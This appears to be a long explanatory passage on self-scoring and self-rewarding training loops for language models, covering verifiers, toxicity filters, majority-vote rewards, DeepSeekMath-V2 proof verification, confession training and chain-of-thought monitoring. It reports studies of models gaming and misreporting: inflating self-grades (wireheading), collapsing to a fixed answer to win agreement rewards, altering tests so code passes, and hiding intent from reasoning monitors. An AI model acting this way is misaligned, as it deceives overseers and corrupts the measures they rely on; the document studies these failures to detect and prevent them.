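Training of the generator stopped after two passes because more training made its solutions too alike. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts peaked early and then fell sharply, although its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving.

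The verifier predicts a value v after every token of a solution. Training minimises the average of (v − c)², where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The best prediction at any point is therefore the fraction of solutions starting the same way that turn out to be correct. The verifier is a separate network, but Cobbe and colleagues usually started it from the generator's weights, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3.

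For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the researchers kept the one the verifier scored highest. This way, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once, so the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small.

The 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions grew to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If, for example, 5% of solutions are correct and one in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every correct one, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing a correct solution and a 9.5% chance of containing a high-scoring wrong one. Larger samples barely raise the first chance, but they raise the second to 33% at 400 solutions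 and 96% at 3,200.

Letting several high-scoring solutions vote improved the results. It worked best with the top three to five solutions in a sample of 100, and about the top 30 in a sample of 3,200. Voting probably helps because wrong solutions that score highly seldom reach the same answer. The researchers found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that verifiers often rely on rough cues, which a wrong solution can match by accident, instead of checking a solution thoroughly.

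This experiment selected answers by score but didn't train the generator on them. Reinforcement learning can optimize against a scorer more strongly than selecting from 400 samples does, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common and the next round starts from the updated model.

### When the highest scores are mostly mistakes

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used automatic scores to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. In one method, they removed web pages from the training data that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, scored above a threshold. In another, the finished model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and a separate classifier picked one it rated very unlikely to be toxic. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

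| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filter on the training data | 17% | 41% |
| Filter on the output | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

Human raters' average toxicity ratings fell largely in step with Perspective's scores. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied. This gap grew with the strength of the filtering, and after the strongest measures, raters judged most of these texts non-toxic.

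This can happen without any change in the scorer. Suppose it flags every toxic text and 1% of harmless ones. In a set of 100 toxic and 900 harmless texts, it flags 109, and 92% of those are toxic. If training then leaves only 2 toxic texts in 1,000, it flags about 12, and only 17% of those are toxic. Lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues also found that terms for social identities were disproportionately common among the false alarms. Of the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score might therefore remove writing about particular groups.

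The strictest training filter kept 22% of the original documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The researchers measured this by loss, the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and about male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for sentences about actresses. Filtering also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and it raised it most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

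Predictions worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, and the original model already predicted the African-American English tweets less well. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), a parallel study that also used tweets, found the same difference between the dialects. Perspective was part of the problem, because it rated the filtered model's continuations of African-American English tweets as more toxic than those of White-aligned English tweets, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

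Loss can also hide this kind of damage when the filter acts on the output. Suppose a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. Filtering then leaves the text with at least ε times its original probability, so the loss for a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε)/n

per token. A filter that blocked 99% of texts about actresses could raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.05, from about 3.4. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large difference in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one isn't evidence of fairness.

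### A model that sets its own reward

If a model's own grade is its reward, it can raise the reward by writing a higher grade, without having to find an answer that fools the scorer. This is a form of wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement that sets a reward instead of earning the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested whether models learn to do this.

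They begin with a proof. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1 and is always available, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. Taking the manipulating action at every step is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No strategy can be worth more, because no reward exceeds 1. A model that works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best gets at most r now, and at most γ/(1 − γ) from all later steps. The advantage of manipulating the reward is therefore at least

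1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r.

When the reward is the grade the model gives itself, the quality of its answer does not affect the reward. If the best honest summaries earn 0.2, the model gets at least 0.8 more by giving itself top marks, whatever the discount factor.

The proof identifies the best strategy but doesn't show that training will find it. It also holds only when r is below 1, because a model that can solve every problem loses nothing by grading itself honestly.

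To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models, under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The last two conditions use the same grading prompt, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

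When Llama's reward was its own grade for its summaries, that reward rose to about 0.95 while the ROUGE score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation on summaries reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and near zero or negative when it wasn't.

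The update rule helps explain why the summaries didn't recover. It reinforces an answer and its grade according to how far the reward exceeds a running average of recent rewards. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, that difference is close to zero, and the updates barely change the model. The rule also reinforces any answer followed by a high grade, even if the answer is bad.

Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time. But single-digit sums are easy for a model of this size, so Mistral may only have kept an ability it had before training.

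### How much of the inflation is real

The inflation figures for summaries are the self-grade minus the ROUGE score, and the two aren't on the same scale. Two good summaries of an article can use quite different words, so a good summary can have a low ROUGE score. Even with ROUGE as its reward, Llama reached only about 0.20. Suppose a model grades a decent summary 0.75, a human reader would also grade it 0.75, and its ROUGE score is 0.20. The calculated inflation is 0.55, the same as in the honest condition, although the grade was fair. That figure is therefore weak evidence that the models were overconfident.

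Comparing the two conditions avoids most of this difficulty, because both use the same scales. Some of the 0.37 increase, from 0.55 to 0.92, probably comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades. For Llama, ROUGE was 0.15 lower when the grade was the reward than in the control condition. Both changes are harmful, but only the rise in grades is inflation in the ordinary sense.

Africa and Ting also suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage models to inflate their grades. A simpler explanation is possible. A grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the outside score. A model that labels 80% of film reviews correctly can inflate its grade by at most 0.20, while a model whose summaries have a ROUGE score of 0.05 can inflate its grade by up to 0.95. The difference in inflation between these tasks may only reflect how much room each leaves for it. Scoring the summaries with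 human ratings from 0 to 1 would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment tested two models, both small by current standards, in short runs on few examples. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not exploit the reward, or might exploit it more subtly. The results show that the failure can occur, but they are little evidence of how often it would occur in a developer's main training, where the grade is rarely the whole reward. In the self-rewarding experiments with Llama 2, for example, the model's scores only determined which of its answers to prefer, and training never directly rewarded it for writing a higher score.

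### Rewarding agreement

When the reward comes from a majority vote, the model can't inflate it by writing a higher number, but it can still raise it by giving the same answer more often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a reward over many rounds, whereas the 2022 experiment with PaLM had trained on votes only once. In each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 32 attempts at each of 16 mathematics problems. An attempt earned 1 if it gave the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise.

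The update compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other 31, and it doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is correct. If 24 attempts give the same answer, each receives a reward of 1, which is about 0.26 above the average of the others (1 − 23/31), and training makes that answer more likely. The other eight each receive 0, about 0.77 below the average of the others (24/31), and their answers become less likely. If all 32 agree, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing more to training.

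The researchers trained on three sets of problems and tested the model on other competition problems.

| Training problems | Number | Result with the vote as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About as good as training with an answer key, but accuracy collapsed after more than two passes |
| AIME competitions, 1983–2023 | 919 | About as good as training with an answer key over ten passes |
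| DAPO, a harder collection | 17,398 | As good at first, then a peak at 400–600 steps and a collapse |

At its peak, accuracy was about twice the original model's on all three. On DAPO, the peak was about 75% of what training with the answer key eventually achieved. At 16 problems per step, a full pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had seen every problem once. On MATH, the model trained for about 1,500 steps without a collapse, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems mattered as well as the length of training.

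The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every problem with a string of incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward, because the attempts always agree. Shafayat and colleagues expect a model to do this when it is easier than learning to solve the problems. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also collapsed on DAPO.

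A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from votes on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution with 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a wheel's maximum speed, it worked out the right formula and again answered 0. Both attempts received the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

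Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse:

- *Stopping early.* They set aside 1% of DAPO with its correct answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set of answers was enough to choose the moment.
- *Fixing the votes.* The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those stored answers throughout. This was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Answering 1 to everything no longer pays, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem, though any wrong votes among them stay wrong.
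- *Using easier problems.* They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model was most often right, or on which its attempts agreed most. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both came close to training with the answer key on the full set. Selecting by agreement requires no correct answers.

On the easier problems, the average reward soon settled at about 0.9, so the model could gain little from further agreement. Shafayat and colleagues note that a collapse could still happen with longer training.

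### How long the gains last

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions with the same reward, without using their answers. The paper reports that the trained model can outperform the majority vote that supplied its reward, and comes close to a model trained on the correct answers to the same questions. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on test questions and found a noticeable but fairly small gain over the original model's majority vote, with no collapse.

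The number of problems may explain the difference from ordinary training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares runs of 600 steps on sets of different sizes, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems from DAPO. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to raise its reward at the expense of accuracy. The model also changed less when trained on the smallest set, ending with a KL divergence from the original of 0.057, about half that of the run with 512 problems.

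These thresholds don't apply to every model, since Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 AIME problems without a collapse. But both studies suggest a similar mechanism. On a small set, the model soon reaches the point where its sampled answers agree on every problem, and it stops receiving useful rewards. A large set keeps supplying problems on which more agreement would raise the reward.

The study also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence. For each of them and for the vote, the researchers tried different temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of attempts and penalties for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting led to a rise followed by a decline, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

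| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far the next-word probabilities are from uniform) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log probability per token | Repetition |
| Low average uncertainty per token | Repetition |

Short answers tend to score higher under the probability reward, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 35% and a 100-token answer scores 0.003%. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage, but then a model can raise its score by adding predictable text, such as a phrase it has just used.

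The starting model also affected how soon the vote failed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed by step 200, but a related model with extra reasoning training kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed by step 40. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training with an answer key.

### From one question to all of them

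On a single question, rewarding agreement with the majority vote strengthens the majority answer whether or not it is right. By the same study's calculation, if each update reached its best possible result, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a share of 40% becomes 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates fall short of that result, so the share grows more slowly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 100%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round, which is the kind of self-confirming error that Tan and colleagues measured.

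*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse, in which a model answers 1 to everything, to the weights that all the questions share. Updates for different questions partly push the weights in a common direction, and this shared push gets stronger as the number of questions grows. Removing it prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The collapse can't be explained only by each question settling on its first majority answer, because that would make a single attempt as accurate as the original vote, which is usually an improvement.

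Shared weights can also help. In the study of set sizes, the researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. When they trained on each of 25 problems separately with a confidence reward, only three answers changed between right and wrong. Training with this reward rarely corrected the answer to the training problem, but it could improve answers to other problems on which the model's confidence was a better guide to correctness.

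Nobody can yet predict reliably which effect will dominate. The theory in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* can rank training runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than a rule that always gives the same answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal account of when a model's votes are reliable. Researchers have proposed many refinements of the vote, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes.

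A self-score can hold up better when checking is much easier than solving. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Qwen models learned Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The model wrote an expression and was rewarded when it judged the expression correct. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but they recovered while its true success rate kept rising. A version trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so even an easy check can fail as a reward if the model doesn't do it properly.

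### Score-seeking within a conversation

A model's outputs can also shift towards what its scorer rates highly while the model's weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies this with essays. One language model is given different prompts to act as the generator, which writes an essay, and the evaluator, which scores it and comments on it. The generator reads the comments in the same conversation and revises the essay, and the two steps repeat. People also rate the essays using the same criteria as the model, so different instructions can't explain a disagreement between their ratings and the model's.

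The researchers define reward hacking as a significant gap between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings. They call it spontaneous because revision can produce it without any training to exploit the evaluator. In the earlier translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, a rule that kept only higher-scoring revisions favoured translations that the model overrated. In the essay experiment, the evaluator's comments can direct the generator towards qualities that raise the score, including some that human readers don't value. If a developer fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring essays, its first drafts would show those qualities too.

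## Outside checks, and how to tell which way a loop is running

In the essay experiment, the problem showed up only in the human ratings, not in the evaluator's scores. Using an outside measure in training corrects more errors than using it only to report results, but it also trains the model to fit the measure's faults. A loop therefore also needs a measure that is not used in training.

### Remedies and the faults they address

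When a scorer shares the generator's mistakes, the most direct remedy is a check that doesn't come from a model. Once it exists, an answer key or a unit test takes little compute to run and rejects a wrong answer even if many attempts agree on it, but it checks only part of the work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept other flawed proofs even when the flaws are obvious. Unit tests have a similar weakness, since a function that should sort any list can pass three tests by returning three stored results.

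Someone therefore has to maintain the tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include using AI agents and manual review to clean training datasets, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit a test environment.

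In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a proof that compiles is correct. Finding formal proofs used to take intensive computation, which the AlphaProof system needed to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Shao and colleagues note that newer systems produce many more valid proofs with the same amount of computation, and one such system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone mistranslates the problem into formal language, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

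Fresh human labels help when a generator's mistakes have become too subtle for the scorer to catch, but subtle mistakes also take people the longest to find. DeepSeek's researchers saved annotators some of that time by giving them several model-written analyses of each proof, so they could check suspected flaws instead of searching for them.

Old human data can also keep a model from losing abilities that the new training doesn't exercise. In a research agenda on AI systems that improve AI systems, Pope cites work at Meta that preserved almost all of a model's earlier performance by mixing in 1% of the old data. He also warns that repeatedly choosing which old examples to keep can amplify a bias, because past choices influence later ones.

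Freezing the scorer, or using a separate one, stops the model from changing the standard it has to meet. Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training with stored votes, and Africa and Ting found less grade inflation when a model's grade no longer set its reward. They caution that a model aware of its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it. A frozen scorer also can't learn to recognise new kinds of mistake, and a separate one requires running another model.

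A scorer can prevent collapse without being very accurate. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested whether checking synthetic data before training could prevent it on two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news. Models trained on unfiltered synthetic data got worse at both, but even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline.

Their theory, for a simple classifier with two labels and plenty of data, has a tipping point. In the notation of the odds formula, training succeeds if

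pt > (1 − p)f,

which means that the verifier keeps more correct labels than wrong ones. If only 40% of the synthetic labels are correct, t/f has to exceed 1.5. The classifier can then become more accurate than its training labels because it is too simple to reproduce scattered mistakes. A language model can memorise individual mistakes, so a bare majority of correct examples may not be enough.

Stopping early limits overoptimisation, but it leaves the scorer's faults in place and gives up any gains that a better scorer would have allowed. Choosing when to stop also requires an outside measure. Accuracy on the items used to choose the stopping point will usually look too high, so a second held-out set gives a fairer estimate.

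### Training a model to check its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 combines several of these remedies. When DeepSeek's researchers had a model write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the verifier first and used it to train the generator to assess its own proofs.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model then learned by reinforcement learning to analyse a proof and predict its score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is

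1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score of 0 and justify it with a flaw that doesn't exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it rated higher but that were no better.

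The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Let s now be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the generator gives itself, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The reward for a response in the right format is

0.76s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

With m = 1, the possible results include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-score | Reward |
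|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and a much higher one for repairing it. Raising its self-score increases the reward only if the verifier agrees with the higher score, which removes the simple exploit in Africa and Ting's experiment. But the verifier can be wrong. If it misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, a generator that reports the flaw and gives itself a 0 loses 0.24 in reward.

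The verifier therefore has to keep improving, which requires labels for the better proofs. Shao and colleagues automated this labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and meta-verification checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they matched expert judgement well in quality checks.

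Repeated checks catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally. If it has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw on each check, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 checks miss the flaw is about 4%. But no number of checks will catch a flaw that the verifier never detects. The automatic procedure would then label the flawed proof correct and train the next verifier to accept it. The generator also starts from the verifier's weights, so the two are likely to miss the same flaws.

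The best evidence that this didn't ruin the training comes from mathematicians, who graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. It also solved four problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

These results required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In each of up to 16 further rounds, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. If each revision also gets 64 analyses, one problem can require about half a million analyses.

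DeepSeekMath-V2 also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, with a single attempt at each proof. DeepSeek's verifier scored the proofs, so the test favoured a generator trained to satisfy that verifier or its earlier versions. The model still had difficulty with the hardest olympiad problems, but when it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

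### Rewarding honesty separately

DeepSeek's reward adds a score for the proof to a score for the self-assessment. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI kept the two rewards separate. After answering a request, the model is asked for a confession, in which it reports which instructions applied, whether it followed them, and where it was unsure. A language model judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

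The method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie. Suppose a model has altered a test so that its code passes. The model can admit this in one sentence, but to deny it, the model has to fool a judge that may be able to see what happened. But if the judge can't detect the misconduct, a denial could be rewarded as much as a confession.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to confess, then tested it on situations that could provoke false claims, broken instructions, hidden misconduct and reward hacking. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Because that figure is a share of all cases, it depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. It would mean that the model confessed to 56% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in 10% of cases, but 91% if it misbehaved in half of them. Training improved the honesty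 of confessions only modestly, because the model often confessed without that training.

Many of the remaining failures were honest mistakes. A model can't confess an error it hasn't detected, so this method does little about errors that the generator and scorer share. Confessions also report misconduct without preventing it. If a developer removed answers with confessions of misconduct from the training data, the loop would again discourage confessing and could favour answers whose faults the model had concealed.

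### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can also learn about a model's conduct from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. A grader that reads a plan to cheat will probably lower the score, which trains the model to avoid cheating, to avoid mentioning it, or both.

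In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's earlier findings about training a chain of thought to meet specific criteria, such as not thinking about reward hacking. This training could improve performance in the short run, but it didn't remove all the misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore prefers not to train the chain of thought this way and to use it for monitoring.

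This separation is hard to maintain in practice. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

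### What to record each round

To tell which way a loop is running, a developer can record four things in each round: the average self-score, an outside measure on held-out items (questions the loop never trains on), the scorer's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, and the variety of the outputs.

Suppose each round has 200 held-out items, and the scorer gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The average self-score is then the share of answers that get a 1.

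| Measure | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-score | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Outside accuracy | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Grade inflation | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Right answers accepted (t) | 100 of 124 (81%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 40 of 76 (53%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| t/f | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 71% | 61% |

Accuracy seems to have fallen, but the evidence is weak. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is

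√(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 0.035 in each round. If the two rounds use different items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.049. The 95% range for the change then runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 8.

The scorer's failure is much clearer. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 35 points (standard error about 7), and grade inflation rose by 0.22 (standard error about 0.06). With t/f close to 1, selection can barely improve the next round. A developer could stop the loop on this evidence without knowing whether accuracy has fallen yet.

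Measuring the change in accuracy itself takes many more items. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of 0.02 on the difference requires

n = (1.96/0.02)² · (0.62 · 0.38 + 0.60 · 0.40) ≈ 4,600

independent items per round. Even then, if the true fall were exactly 0.02, the measured fall would be statistically significant only about half of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,300 items per round.

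Using the same items in both rounds reduces these numbers, because the difficulty of the questions no longer varies between the two measurements. Only the answers that change affect the result. If a share b of answers goes from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, accuracy changes by c − b, with a standard error of

√((b + c − (c − b)²)/n).

Suppose 12 of the 200 answers go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by 0.02, but the standard error is now 0.022 instead of 0.049. Reducing the margin of error to 0.02 would take about 960 items, roughly a fifth as many as before. The 200 items are still too few to show that the fall is real, since 20 tosses of a fair coin split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time.

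Pairing helps less when many answers change. A model that samples its answers at random will change some of them even without an update, so it is useful to average several attempts per question. Frequent testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 40% chance of producing at least one in ten independent rounds, so a developer should confirm a surprising result on new questions.

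Several attempts per question also provide a measure of variety. If c of n attempts at a question are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one correct attempt in 32, the chance for k = 8 is 25%. Averaging this over all questions estimates pass@k. If it falls for large k while single-attempt accuracy rises, the model is losing variety, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues. For essays and other open-ended text, developers can track length and repeated phrases instead.

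### A gain that the scores didn't cause

Rising accuracy doesn't prove that the self-scores helped. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding agreement with a majority vote raised it by about 27 points, and rewarding correct answers by about 29. A developer who tried only the majority vote might have credited the votes with all 27 points, although random rewards would have produced most of that gain.

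Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain had to come from something else in the training. The researchers traced it to a limit on how far one update can change a probability. The limit acts unevenly and tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This Qwen model often reasoned by writing code, even though it couldn't run it, and its answers were more accurate when it wrote code. Training made this habit more common. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, which didn't have the same useful habit.

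*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests another cause, that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the test problems during its original training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, accurate rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards didn't. Held-out items should therefore be newer than the model where possible.

To measure how much the self-scores contribute, a developer can run the same loop with the scores shuffled among the answers to each question. This keeps the same mix of high and low scores but breaks their connection with quality. If the loop uses scores to filter answers, the shuffled version trains on the same number of answers, picked at random. If accuracy rises by 8 points with the real scores and 6 with shuffled ones, the real scores account for about 2 points of the gain. Both versions need several runs, because a difference that small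 could come from chance.

### When there is no outside measure

No test or answer key exists for much of what people ask of a model, such as advice or an argument about policy, but a developer can still have experts read a small random sample of its outputs. If they read 60 accepted outputs and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate, fewer than 5% of samples that size would contain none. The sample has to be random, since picking outputs with low scores would mostly turn up errors the scorer already catches. Experts should also read some rejected outputs to check whether the scorer is discarding good ones.

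A researcher can also test the scorer with planted errors. They take outputs that experts consider sound, insert a wrong figure or remove a step in half of them, and count how often the scorer accepts the sound outputs and the altered ones. These two rates are estimates of t and f. A scorer that misses planted errors is clearly unfit, but one that catches them may still miss the model's own errors, which may be harder to spot.

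Some checks can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. A model that gives contradictory answers to two wordings of the same question has made at least one mistake. Disagreement between unrelated models is a similar warning, and the experts can use it to choose which outputs to examine. But neither check should be used as a reward, because a loop that rewards agreement can collapse, as the one based on majority vote did.

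Developers can also track how a model's behaviour changes over many rounds, which is the aim of Pope's agenda. In his example, a model with a slight bias against a demographic group filters "factually implausible" texts out of its own training data. It might keep hostile texts about the group and remove favourable ones, which would make the next version more biased. Asking every version the same questions about the group could reveal the shift, but someone outside the loop would still have to decide whether the new answers were better or worse.

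If developers can't get even a small expert sample, they can only limit the possible damage. They can run fewer rounds, set a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, and include human data that the scorer can't remove. These measures restrict how far a bad judgement can spread, but they also restrict improvement.
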